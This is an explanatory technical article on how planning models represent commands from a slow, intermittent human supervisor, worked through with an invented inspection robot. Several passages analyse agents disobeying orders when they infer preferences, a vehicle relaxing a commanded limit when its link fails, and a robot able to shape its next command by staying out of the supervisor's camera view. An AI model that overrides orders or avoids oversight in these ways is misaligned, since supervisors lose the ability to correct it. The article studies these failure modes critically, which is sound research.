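# Planning for autonomous agents under intermittent human supervision

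## A fast agent and a slow supervisor

An autonomous agent under intermittent supervision is a robot or software system that chooses its own actions, often once a second or faster, while a human supervisor gives it a command every few minutes, hours or days. Examples include a Mars rover, a machine that patrols a chemical plant, and a program that writes code while its user does something else. A command can be a single action, a goal ("inspect pump 4"), a restriction ("keep out of the north aisle"), a conditional order ("if the gauge reads above 8 bar, come back") or a stop. Between commands the agent has to keep working by itself. Planning for such agents is awkward because the usual mathematical models of choice have one decision-maker working at one speed, while these systems have two working at different speeds, and the supervisor is absent most of the time.

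### Supervisory control

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control, and its standard description comes from Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, apply the term where people set a computer's initial conditions, adjust it intermittently and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop. That is, the computer measures what happens and corrects its next action accordingly, as a thermostat does. The name comes from office supervision, in which a manager gives general directives, and staff turn them into detailed work and report back a summary. In the simplest machine case, an elevator operator sees a passenger coming and presses a button to reverse the door's automatic closing.

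Some engineers use the term more loosely, for a computer that expands a command into detailed movements with no feedback from the surroundings. Once the supervisor goes away, such a machine can handle only what the supervisor foresaw, and it will drive into a door that somebody has shut since the command was given. Sheridan and Hennessy add that the supervisor may be unable to tell whether the machine uses feedback, because everything he or she sees comes through the computer.

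*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) describes Sheridan's cycle in five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. The supervisor first works out what the machine can do and settles the goals, limits and strategy, then teaches the machine by turning the plan into instructions. While the machine runs, the supervisor monitors whether it is progressing as intended, and intervenes to revise the instructions or take more direct control. Afterwards, the supervisor reviews the run to learn something for the next plan. Sheridan and Hennessy call teaching "instructing", while a list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society calls it "programming" and adds diagnosing problems as a sixth function.

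The stages form loops that run at different speeds. Small adjustments during monitoring come at very short intervals. An intervention that sends the supervisor back to teaching takes longer, and the path from learning to a new plan is the slowest. Commands, as the term is used here, come from teaching and intervening, and either can take a lot of human work. After the Mars rover Opportunity sank into a sand ripple in 2005, getting it out took 39 sols (Martian days) of analysis, planning and command sequencing on the ground, according to *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026).

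Supervisory control lies between teleoperation, in which a person steers every movement from a console, and full autonomy, which needs no person. *Robotic Supervised Autonomy* (Li, 2019) divides this range into four levels. At the lowest, a person sets a goal state and the robot adjusts only its own status to reach it, without adapting to its surroundings. The next two levels add perception and then specialist skill, but both still need continuous supervision. Only a fourth-level robot works like a human expert and consults a person when it judges that it needs to. Intermittent supervision fits the fourth level best, but only loosely, because Li grades robots mainly by perception and task difficulty, and a simple machine with a simple job can also go an hour without a command.

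### Why the supervisor is mostly absent

Sheridan and Hennessy observe that a supervisor cannot follow every event in a complex, semi-autonomous system, and may be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with all the information available. Bainbridge (1983) discussed the classic approach to automation, which leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, and argued that automating an industrial process may add to the problems with its human operator. An operator in that role has little to do for long stretches and then has to deal with the hardest cases.

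Communication delay is a separate obstacle. *Integrating AI Planning for Telepresence with Time Delays* (Johnston and Rabe, 2006) describes a supervisor working with Robonaut, a NASA humanoid robot, across delays of 2 to 10 seconds. If the supervisor waits for the robot to confirm each task before ordering the next, the waiting adds D/T times the working time, where D is the delay and T is the length of a task. With two-second tasks and a ten-second delay, for example, each task takes 12 seconds, 10 of which are spent waiting. Johnston and Rabe instead let the supervisor work ahead of the robot. When the plan has to change, their software returns to the last state the robot has confirmed. This is much faster, but the supervisor is now giving commands for a situation they have not yet seen, and some of those commands will be wrong.

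On Mars, the communication delay prevents operators on Earth from steering a rover in real time. *Bandwidth, Latency, and 400 Million Kilometers* (Masood, Gupta and Vasisht, 2026) puts the one-way delay at roughly 3 to 22 minutes and notes that the Sun can block communication for up to two weeks. Rover teams typically send a new activity plan once per sol. For 28 years, human drivers have planned routes as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, according to *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). NASA used a generative AI model to choose the waypoints for two drives in December 2025, but this did not shorten the delay.

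Perseverance also shows that a single figure for autonomy can mislead, because a rover can do most of its driving autonomously and still travel only short distances between commands. Its onboard navigation system handled about 90% of 32.1 km of driving, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). Yet *Planetary Exploration 3.0* puts the longest distance it has driven without human involvement from the ground on the order of hundreds of metres.

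One person may also supervise several agents. Sheridan and Hennessy call this fanning out from one supervisor to many low-level controllers a proven principle of organisation. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents that work for one person and stop at the same time, one to ask which time zone defines a business day and the other to ask whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. One agent has to wait while the person deals with the other's question.

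Finally, agents can decide too fast for a supervisor to keep up. In *Physical AI* (2026), a robot receives motion targets at 50 Hz, or 180,000 an hour, which is too many for a person to read. The number of actual decisions is smaller, because a robot may compute 50 targets at once and then carry them out over a second. But even one decision a second makes 28,800 in an eight-hour shift. A better radio link would reduce delay but not the number of decisions. Masood and colleagues propose computing satellites in Mars orbit to shorten the wait for data processing, but they still leave the objectives that need human judgment to Earth.

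### Three lengths of time

It is easy to run together three durations that need separate names.

The command interval is the time from one command to the next. For a Mars rover it is typically one sol.

The command duration is how long a command stays in force. If a supervisor says at noon, "Keep out of the north aisle until the shift ends", and the shift ends at six, the command has a duration of six hours, even if the supervisor gives another command half a minute later. A duration can also be shorter than the interval, which leaves the agent with no valid command for part of the interval.

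Response time is the time between the agent's request for a decision and the supervisor's answer. If one of those coding agents asks about the time zone at 10:00 and the developer replies at 10:20, the response time is 20 minutes. It includes any communication delay in both directions. Based on the figures from Masood and colleagues, a question from Mars would have a response time of at least 6 to 44 minutes, even if the supervisor answered immediately. The command interval does not reliably predict response time. A supervisor who sends a plan every morning may answer an urgent question within a minute, or may not see it until the next morning.

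### The inspection robot

The remaining worked examples use the same invented robot. It inspects a plant, chooses an action once a second, moves at 0.5 metres a second, and receives a new command every 30 seconds on average. So it makes about 30 choices and can travel about 15 metres between commands.

How long a robot waits for a command depends on how the commands are spaced, as well as on the average interval of 30 seconds. If they arrive at regular intervals, a robot that runs into trouble at a random moment waits about 15 seconds on average, and never more than 30. If instead each second brings a command with probability 1/30, independently of earlier commands, the mean wait from any moment is 30 seconds, and about 13% of the intervals last more than a minute, long enough for the robot to travel 30 metres. A safety margin that is ample when commands are regular can therefore fail when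 they arrive at random.

### The Markov decision process

The standard model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *The Oversight Game* (2025) gives the usual definition, which has these parts:

- A state $s$ describes the situation at one step. For the robot it might be position and battery charge.
- An action $a$ is what the decision-maker does in that step, such as moving half a metre east or reading a gauge.
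- The transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It depends on nothing earlier than $s$, and this is what "Markov" means.
- The reward $R(s,a)$ is a number for how good the immediate result is.
- A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for every state, an action or a probability for each action.
- The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks rewards by the same proportion for every step of delay.

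The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

A planner looks for the policy with the highest value. It need not compare whole futures one by one, because the best value obeys the Bellman equation:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{*}(s')\right]$$

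The best the decision-maker can expect from a state is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. The values on the right come from the same equation, so a computer can start from a guess and apply the equation repeatedly until the values converge.

As an example, suppose the robot is in a corridor and has time for one reading. A gauge 10 metres to the east is worth a reward of 1, another 5 metres to the west is worth 0.9, and $\gamma$ is 0.99 per second. The east gauge is 20 steps away, so its value is $0.99^{20} \approx 0.818$. The west gauge is 10 steps away, so its value is $0.9 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.814$. The robot goes east because that value is slightly higher.

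A discount factor is chosen for a particular step length, which causes trouble when the supervisor is slow. At 0.99 per second, a reward 30 seconds away keeps 74% of its weight, but a reward an hour away keeps less than a millionth of a billionth. Anything the supervisor wants by the end of the shift therefore adds almost nothing to the agent's total discounted reward. To keep three quarters of the weight over an hour, the factor has to be about 0.99992 per second.

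In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the decision-maker sees the state only indirectly, through observations such as a blurred camera image. It therefore chooses actions based on its belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates that belief after every action and observation.

### What the ordinary model leaves out

Four seconds after setting off, the robot in the corridor is 2 metres east of its starting point, and the supervisor sends a command to read the west gauge. The command changes nothing in the MDP, because the state is the robot's position and the definition doesn't include commands. The east gauge is now worth 0.851 and the west gauge 0.782, so the best policy is still to keep going east.

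One thing an MDP leaves out is who chooses each action. It has a single policy that selects every action, so anyone else can appear only as part of the environment. If the supervisor stops the robot as it tries to move east, then in the model the action "move east" has left its position unchanged. A jammed wheel would have the same effect, so a planner built on this model will treat the two events alike and may well look for a way around both.

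An MDP also doesn't represent the time between decisions. Its steps are equally spaced, and the decision-maker chooses at every one. A decision epoch is a moment at which somebody may choose. The robot has one every second, while the supervisor has one about every thirty seconds, possibly at irregular moments the robot cannot predict.

An action in an MDP lasts one step, while a command like "keep out of the north aisle" should govern every step for the next six hours. Two robots with the same position and battery charge may need different next moves if only one is under that restriction, but a state made up of position and charge doesn't distinguish them. A modeller can add the command to the state, and many do. But then somebody has to supply the probability of each new command and a rule for when an old one lapses, and the definition of an MDP provides neither. Semi-Markov models, in which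 the time between decisions varies, and options, which are courses of action lasting several steps, address part of this problem.

The same omissions raise practical questions for designers of real systems. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) says that the architecture of a space robot should specify who may approve or cancel an action, and what the robot may do locally when assistance does not arrive by a deadline. The second requirement amounts to specifying a default behaviour, which is what an agent does when no valid command is in force. This default can govern most of an agent's actions. If the inspection robot received a command every 30 seconds and each command held for 10, the default would decide twenty of every thirty actions.

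## How decision models represent a command

When the supervisor tells the inspection robot to read the west gauge, a modeller can treat the command as an action to copy, evidence of what the supervisor wants, a change in the reward, a limit on what the robot may do, or a rule for a later case. This choice determines how much freedom the robot has between commands.

Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, sorts the instructions a person can give to an unmanned military vehicle into five kinds: a goal, a plan, things to avoid, things to achieve, and a "policy", meaning a set of scores for how good or bad various outcomes would be. A subordinate given a goal may use any available means, while one given a plan must follow its steps regardless of the outcome. With every kind except the policy, the subordinate must also report when it cannot comply. Miller recommends policies for supervisors who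 have to give orders well in advance, for circumstances they mostly can't foresee. Most of the mathematical models do not represent the subordinate's report, and this omission matters more when the supervisor checks in only once an hour.

### Following the intent of an order

In *Constrained intelligent action*, Ephrati and Rosenschein (1992) present an early model of what they call non-absolute control. A supervisor issues orders to a subordinate, as a person on Earth might to a semi-autonomous vehicle on Mars. The two have essentially the same goals, but the vehicle has some information the person lacks. It should therefore use its judgment and do what the person really intended, as far as it can.

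The subordinate starts from the supervisor's intended plan and may replace it with another. To choose the replacement, it measures how much each candidate plan differs from the intended one. *Planning to please* (Ephrati and Rosenschein, 1993) extends this approach to any case in which one agent wants to follow another's plan as closely as possible.

A distance measure gives the right answer only if it already reflects what the supervisor cares about. Suppose the supervisor sends the inspection robot to pump 4 by the north aisle, and the robot finds a pallet blocking the aisle halfway along. It could take the south aisle or stop at the pallet. If distance means the difference between final positions, the southern route is closer to the order because it ends at the pump. If distance means the length of floor on which the robot's route differs from the ordered one, stopping may be closer. And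 if the supervisor chose the north aisle because people were working in the south one, the southern route is the worse choice.

The model also depends on shared goals. *Incentive to Work*, by Ephrati, Perry and Rosenschein, considers subordinates that work only for payment, such as robots from different manufacturers that receive a goal on Mars "from time to time". If the supervisor pays every robot the same amount once the job is finished, each has an incentive to let the others do the work, and the job may never get done. The paper proposes a prize that shrinks with delay and pays each robot slightly more than the largest cost any one of them bears. The robots take turns, and the last one gains by finishing, so the one before it gains by doing its share, and so on back to the first. In the basic version, the supervisor must know the costs, durations and order of the work beforehand. The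 remaining models assume shared goals.

### An order as evidence

Non-absolute control assumes that the subordinate can tell what the supervisor intended. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, make the robot learn this from the orders themselves. In their model, the supervision POMDP, the person orders an action at every step, and the robot then carries out an action of its own choice, which may or may not be the one ordered. The model has seven parts:

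$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, R, T, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

The states $S$, actions $A$, transition function $T$ and discount factor $\gamma$ are those of an ordinary MDP. Orders also come from $A$, so each order names a single action. $\Theta$ is the set of preferences the person might have. The person's true preferences, $\theta \in \Theta$, never change, and the person knows them but the robot doesn't. $P_0$ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and preferences before the first order. The reward is a weighted sum, $R(s,a) = \theta^{T}\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ lists features of an action, such as its noise or energy use, and $\theta$ gives the weight of each. The robot observes the state and the order but not $\theta$, so the model is a POMDP.

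A perfectly rational person always orders the best action. A "noisily rational" person makes mistakes, and makes costly ones less often:

$$\pi_H(a \mid s;\theta) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a;\theta)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Q(s,a;\theta)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. The person nearly always gives the best order when $\beta$ is close to 0, and gives nearly random orders when $\beta$ is very large.

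Milli and colleagues compare two kinds of robot. One is blindly obedient and carries out every order. The other uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a person's preferences, $\theta$, from their choices, and then takes the best action for its estimate of $\theta$. That estimate can be the posterior mean, which averages all possible preferences, weighted by their probability given the orders and the robot's starting assumptions. It can also be the maximum likelihood estimate, which ignores those assumptions and is the set of preferences that would make the orders received most probable.

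Suppose the inspection robot's supervisor cares about only one of the two gauges in the corridor. Reading that one is worth 1 and reading the other is worth 0. The robot starts out 80% sure that the supervisor wants the east gauge, and $\beta$ is 1, so the supervisor names the right gauge 73% of the time. An order to go west lowers the probability of the east gauge from 80% to 60%, which is still more than half, so a robot that uses the posterior mean disobeys and goes east. A second order to go west lowers it to 35%, and the robot turns round. A robot that uses maximum likelihood goes west at the first order, because that order is more probable if the supervisor wants the west gauge.

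If orders come every second, a robot that disobeys one travels half a metre the wrong way before the supervisor can repeat it. If orders come every 30 seconds, the robot may travel 15 metres. The model does not capture this difference because it has an order precede every action.

#### Obedience against value

For their proofs, Milli and colleagues simplify the model so that each state is independent of the one before, and the robot only has to find the best action for the present step. They measure obedience as the probability that the robot does what the order said, and the "autonomy advantage" as the extra reward the robot expects to earn over carrying out the order $o_n$:

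$$\mathcal{O}_n = P(a_n = o_n), \qquad \Delta_n = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_n,a_n) - R(s_n,o_n)\right]$$

A robot's advantage is how much more it earns than it would by following every order, so a robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero and must sometimes disobey to do better. The best possible robot acts on the posterior mean of the person's preferences, and its advantage is never negative. It always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational. With enough orders, any robot whose estimate settles on the true preferences reaches the largest possible advantage, and by then it obeys only optimal orders. A robot can gain more when its supervisor is worse, but it takes longer to do so because the orders are weaker evidence of the person's preferences.

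How early a robot starts to disobey depends on which estimate it uses. If any robot of this kind would follow the first order, one that uses the maximum likelihood estimate will too. A robot that uses the posterior mean may still disobey, because its starting assumptions can outweigh the order, as they did in the corridor.

None of these robots will follow an order if no set of preferences makes the ordered action the best one. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions, whose features are $(-1,-1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Whatever the weights, one of the outer actions is at least as good as the middle one, so the robot never chooses the middle one except in a tie. An order to stop could easily have this problem. If standing still scores zero on every feature, and driving forward and driving back have exactly opposite features, standing still will never be the single best action.

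#### When the robot's model of the person is wrong

All this assumes that the robot has the right model of its supervisor. Milli and colleagues tested two kinds of error in that model. The first is a wrong value for $\beta$, the person's reliability. This error doesn't affect the maximum likelihood robot, because changing $\beta$ scales the estimated weights without changing which action comes out best. It can change what the posterior-mean robot does. In the corridor, a robot that assumes $\beta = 0.5$ instead of 1 obeys the first order to go west.

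A wrong list of features does more damage. Milli and colleagues simulated a maximum likelihood robot with ten actions, ten relevant features and $\beta = 2$, giving it either too many features or too few. With irrelevant extra features, the robot was more obedient than with the right list, but it still eventually reached the full advantage. With features missing, it was less obedient than with the right list and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. For example, if the inspection robot's supervisor keeps ordering detours round wet floor, but the robot's features cover only distance and battery charge, the robot can explain the detours only as mistakes or as a liking for long drives. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

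They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and calculates whether it would have followed each one had it been the first. A maximum likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always have done so. If the proportion it would have followed is too low, the robot keeps obeying permanently. A trial period of ten orders improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the results of the others. The inspection robot receives ten orders in about five minutes, while a Mars rover takes ten sols to receive as many.

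The evidence consists of proofs and simulations with randomly drawn preferences, not tests with people. The off-switch game, an earlier model of whether a robot would let a person turn it off, takes the robot's uncertainty about preferences as given. The newer model improves on it by having the robot learn preferences from orders, which is useful when commands are rare. A blindly obedient robot has nothing to do in the 29 seconds out of 30 without an order, while a robot with an estimate of $\theta$ can act on it every second. The weakness is that the model assumes $\theta$ never changes. If a supervisor wants the east gauge in the morning and the west one after lunch, the robot will infer that the supervisor makes mistakes.

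### A command as a change of reward

People who supervise robots from a distance usually give commands such as "push the large box" and leave individual actions, such as steering, to the robot. *Multi-Agent Planning with High-Level Human Guidance*, by Wu, Zilberstein and Jennings, introduces a model for such commands called the HL-DEC-POMDP, a decentralised POMDP with humans in the loop. In a decentralised POMDP, several agents share one reward, but each acts only on its own observations.

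Wu and colleagues add a set $C$ of commands and let the reward depend on the current command, so $R(s,a)$ becomes $R(s,c,a)$. Under the command "push small boxes", agents earn rewards only for pushing small boxes. Another command, "automatic", restores the original rewards. Commands don't change the transition function, because a supervisor at a distant base station can move things only through the agents. Each agent's policy maps the command and the agent's own history of observations and actions to its next action. The agents alone decide how to carry out the command, but they cannot question it, and if the reward for "push small boxes" is badly written, they will still pursue that reward as written.

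To plan ahead, the agents' planner must estimate which command will come next. Wu and colleagues supply a command model, $\delta(c' \mid c, s')$, which gives the probability that the next command is $c'$ given the present command $c$ and the next state $s'$. The simplest version, the fixed model, assumes that the present command will stay in force to the end. They also learn a model from logs of earlier runs by adjusting $\delta$ to raise the expected reward. Because $\delta$ is adjusted to raise reward rather than to predict people accurately, the modeled supervisor will tend to give better commands than the real one.

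Finding the best joint policy exactly is out of reach for all but very short runs, so the planning algorithm approximates. It works backwards from the last step:

- It simulates many runs up to the current step, with random actions or some other rough policy, and counts how often each state and each command occurs. This gives a pair of distributions, one over states and one over commands.
- For each such pair it finds a joint policy that does well from there, given the policies it has already found for later steps.
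- It calculates the value of every policy it has kept, for every state and every command, and moves one step back.

It keeps only a limited number of policies at each step, which stops the count from exploding as runs get longer.

The basic version lets the supervisor issue a command at every step. Wu and colleagues call this unrealistic because humans respond slowly and communication can be delayed, so they add a version in which the supervisor chooses a command only every $\tau$ steps and it stays fixed in between.

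Thirty people tested the system in two simulated tasks. In one, two robots try to meet in a corner of a 3×3 grid, and occasionally one corner becomes worth 100 times as much as the others. In the other, two robots push boxes, and an animal may be hiding behind one of them. Only the human can see which corner is valuable or where the animal is. Five people worked with policies based on the fixed command model. Wu and colleagues used their logs to learn a new model, which a second group then used.

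| Steps between commands | Meeting task: reward (learned / fixed model) | Box task: reward (learned / fixed model) | Runs in which robots injured the animal (learned / fixed model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 189.69 / 133.70 | 45.10 / 43.48 | 0.7% / 0.9% |
| 3 | 175.28 / 114.88 | 26.31 / 18.17 | 4.2% / 4.9% |
| 7 | 154.34 / 94.12 | 11.82 / 9.75 | 35.5% / 42.7% |
| No human | 24.95 | −11.34 | 87.1% |

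Wu and colleagues say that their commands worked well despite the delays. That seems fair for the meeting task, where the reward with a command every seven steps was still about six times what the robots earned alone. The animals did much worse. With the learned model, the share of runs with an injury rose from under 1% to more than a third when the interval between commands grew from one step to seven. A command to push the left box helps little once the animal has moved behind it, and the robots cannot detect that move. The comparison between the two command models is also weaker than it looks, because different people used each model and the first group had only five members.

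Before passing on a command, the system works out which command it would have chosen. If the two differ, it shows its suggestion and asks the supervisor to confirm or change the command. It shows the suggestion only after the supervisor has decided, to avoid biasing the decision. Most participants didn't notice that the task had restarted until the system asked them to confirm, and they made more mistakes when tired. The check is useful, but the suggestion comes from the same model, which doesn't include the animal.

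### A command as a restriction or advice

A supervisor can also mark places and actions as good or bad without changing the goal. *Augmenting Markov Decision Processes with Advising* (Vanhée, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2019) describes the Advice-MDP, which replaces the reward function with five kinds of advice: goal states, forbidden states, desired states, undesired states, and actions that the robot may not take in certain states. The supervisor draws the advice on a map on a wrist-worn tablet, using red for forbidden, orange for undesired and green for desired, and the robot plans its route accordingly.

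The planner applies the five kinds of advice in order of priority rather than adding them into one sum. It first deletes the forbidden actions, so no policy can include them. It then finds the best compromise between reaching goals and staying out of forbidden states. It uses desired and undesired states only to choose between actions that do equally well on that compromise. To compare actions, it calculates for each kind of advice how far an action falls short of the best achievable result, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst available. This ordering prevents the robot from crossing forbidden states because there are many desired states on the other side.

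Vanhée and colleagues tested a real robot by having it try to reach a point beyond a virtual hole that its planner had no information about. Without advice, the robot fell in. With advice, the operator spent 8.1 seconds marking the hole, and the run took 43.4 seconds. Steering by hand was faster, at 27.2 seconds, but occupied the operator throughout. Having the operator reject planned routes until the robot planned a good one took 75.2 seconds, including 34.9 seconds of the operator's time. The marks stay on the map for later runs, so advice suits a supervisor who is about to leave.

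However, the robot is meant to enter a forbidden state, marked as a red zone, if that is the only way to the goal. If the inspection robot's supervisor marks the north aisle red and then asks for a reading that can only be taken there, the robot will go in. To keep it out, the supervisor has to forbid the action of entering. Vanhée and colleagues name two other weak points: operator mistakes, and changes in the surroundings that make old advice wrong. Their map has no expiry dates, so a red mark meant for one shift stays until somebody erases it. The advice is also limited to five kinds, none of which lets the supervisor tell the robot that some empty crates will move if pushed, something a human driver can see.

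### Orders for cases that have not happened yet

A supervisor can decide in advance what the agent should do in a given situation, instead of returning to deal with it when it arises. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes doing this for autonomous weapons through "advance control directives", based on the advance care directives in which patients state which treatments they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would work with a system in simulations and exercises and then authorise particular actions for particular future circumstances.

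Devitt considers machines that act too fast for a person to follow, such as automatic defences against cyberattack, and machines that do so little for so long that nobody can keep paying attention, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol. The preparation would slow the fast system down in simulation, and speed the slow one up, until a person can judge its decisions one by one. The agent then receives a set of authorised actions with their conditions, and chooses only within them. Devitt leaves the prohibitions and operating limits to those who write each directive. She considers it an open question whether autonomous systems behave predictably enough for such a contract.

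*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase more loosely. It starts from mission command, a military practice in which commanders state their intent and subordinates decide how to achieve it. In its fictional example, an uncrewed ground vehicle has to take a wounded soldier to surgery and offers its commander three routes. The commander picks the middle one and puts concealment before speed. The vehicle must report if its risk of detection rises above normal limits, and must notify the commander with a recommendation if a deviation adds more than 5% to the travel time.

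The vehicle first slows down to raise less dust. This adds 2 to 3%, which is within its limits, so it only sends a message. Then it meets a fallen tree. The detour adds 7%, and the vehicle asks for guidance, but the message fails because it is in a communications dead zone. It takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour and approves it while the vehicle is partway round.

Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as good initiative, and for a soldier who needs surgery it probably was. But the order didn't cover what to do if the commander could not be reached, so the vehicle fell back on the general intent and relaxed a specific limit. An agent that does this gets more freedom whenever the link fails, which is when nobody can correct it. If the commander had set the 5% limit for a reason missing from the vehicle's information, such as a bridge due to close, the same reasoning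 would have led to disaster. Adding "if you can't reach me within two minutes, take the shorter way" (or "wait") to the order would have helped.

A conditional order also needs memory. "If the gauge reads above 8 bar, come back" is simple to represent while the robot is looking at the gauge, but once the robot is back in the corridor, the model needs a record that the reading was high.

### Putting the command into the state

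All these kinds of command can survive the supervisor's silence by the same construction. The modeller puts the current command $c$ into the state, so that the agent plans over pairs $(s,c)$ and has a best action for each pair. The transition function for the pair, which Wu and colleagues use inside their planner, is

$$P(s',c' \mid s,c,a) = T(s' \mid s,a)\;\delta(c' \mid c,s')$$

The world state changes as before, and $\delta$ then determines whether the command stays, changes or lapses. With $R(s,c,a)$ as the reward, the ordinary Bellman equation applies to the pairs $(s,c)$. The reward encodes goals, the list of actions available in $(s,c)$ encodes prohibitions, and $\delta$ encodes conditional orders. For example, when the gauge reads above 8 bar, the command changes from "inspect, and come back if the pressure is high" to "come back" without further input from the supervisor. If orders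 serve as evidence, as in the supervision POMDP, the state must also include the robot's beliefs about what the supervisor wants.

For the inspection robot, let $p$ be the probability that a command arrives in a given second, here 1/30. Let $\nu(c' \mid s')$ be the probability that an arriving command is $c'$, and let $\ell$ be the probability that the old command lapses in a second without a new one. Write $\varnothing$ for "no command in force". If a new command replaces the old one, then for any current command $c$ other than $\varnothing$:

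$$\delta(c' \mid c,s') = \begin{cases} (1-p)(1-\ell) + p\,\nu(c \mid s') & \text{same command } (c'=c)\\[2pt] p\,\nu(c' \mid s') & \text{new command } (c' \neq c,\ c' \neq \varnothing)\\[2pt] (1-p)\,\ell & \text{no command } (c'=\varnothing) \end{cases}$$

The first line has two terms because the supervisor may also repeat the current command. If no command is in force, it stays that way with probability $1-p$.

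Suppose that there are only two commands, "read the east gauge" and "read the west gauge", that 60% of arriving commands are for the east, and that $\ell$ is 1/60, a constant chosen only to keep the example short. The probabilities for the next second are then:

| Next second | If the command now is "read the east gauge" | If there is no command now |
|---|---|---|
| Read the east gauge | 97.1% | 2.0% |
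| Read the west gauge | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| No command | 1.6% | 96.7% |

In the long run the robot has no command about a third of the time, even though commands arrive every 30 seconds on average and would last a minute if nothing replaced them.

This fixes the problem with the ordinary MDP, in which an order to read the west gauge had no effect on a robot already 2 metres along its way east. Let a reading earn 1 if the supervisor's current command $c$ specifies it and 0 otherwise. When the order arrives, $c$ changes and reading the east gauge becomes worth nothing. Reading the west gauge, 14 steps away, is worth about $0.99^{14} \approx 0.87$ if the command doesn't change on the way, so the robot turns round.

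The planner also moves the robot when no command is in force. No reading earns a reward then, but the planner still compares places to wait. The gauges are 30 steps apart. Leaving aside later changes of command, waiting at the east gauge is worth about 0.90 at the moment the next command arrives, waiting halfway is worth 0.86, and waiting at the west gauge is worth 0.84. So the robot drives to the east gauge and waits there. This default follows from the guess that 60% of commands are for the east, not from a designer's choice, and it may be a bad one if people are working beside that gauge. A designer who wants the robot to stay put when it has no command has to specify that separately.

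The number of states also grows quickly with the number of restrictions. Ten restrictions that a supervisor can switch on and off independently make 1,024 possible values of $c$, and the planner needs a best action for each value in every position. Because $\nu$ depends on the state, the robot can influence its next command by choosing where to be, for example by staying out of view of the supervisor's camera.

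A constant $p$ also means that commands arrive at random. If they instead arrive exactly every 30 seconds, the pair $(s,c)$ doesn't record whether the last command came two seconds ago or 28 seconds ago, unless the modeller adds a clock.

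## Joining two decision rates in one model

Once the command is part of the state, the agent can choose an action at every step while the supervisor chooses a command at only some of them. Suppose that a command arrives at any given step with probability $p$ and holds until the next one arrives. Let $U(s,c)$ be the best value the agent can expect in state $s$ under command $c$. Then

$$U(s,c) = \max_{a}\Big[R(s,c,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\Big((1-p)\,U(s',c) + p\sum_{c'} \nu(c' \mid s')\,U(s',c')\Big)\Big]$$

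The agent maximises over actions at every step, but it averages over future commands, weighting each by its probability $\nu$, because it doesn't choose them. If it maximised over commands too, it would plan as if the supervisor always gave the most rewarding one. Beside the east gauge, for example, the robot would expect every new command to be "read the east gauge".

This equation advances in one-second steps. The supervisor makes no decision in most of those seconds, so a model of the supervisor's choices can skip them.

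### The semi-Markov decision process

A semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) has the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an MDP, plus a probability distribution for the time until the next decision epoch. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) explains that the process is called "semi-Markov" because this time can follow any distribution. The distribution must still depend only on the present state and action.

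The Bellman equation follows from splitting the total reward in two. Suppose the supervisor gives command $c$ in state $s$ and next gets to choose $\tau$ steps later, where $\tau$ is random. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the total discounted reward is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t = \sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^{\tau}\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\gamma^j r_{\tau+j}$$

The first sum on the right is what the agent earns before the next command. The second is the total from the next command onwards, and its expected value depends only on the state at that moment, $s_\tau$. With the best choice of command each time, this gives

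$$V^*(s) = \max_{c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^{\tau}V^*(s_\tau)\;\middle|\;s,c\right]$$

If $\tau$ is always 1, this is the ordinary Bellman equation.

The factor $\gamma^\tau$ must stay inside the expectation because a command's duration may be correlated with its outcome. Gebhardt, Oulasvirta and Hilliges (2020), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning as a Model of Human Task Interleaving*, give a compact form that multiplies a probability for the duration by a separate probability for the next state, which is correct only if the two are independent. Suppose the supervisor sends the inspection robot to look at a valve. Half the time, the robot arrives after 10 steps in a state worth 1. Otherwise, it gives up after 50 steps in a state worth 0. At a discount of 0.99 per step, the command is worth $0.5 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.452$. Multiplying the average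 discount by the average value gives 0.377, which is too low because the successful trips are also the shorter ones.

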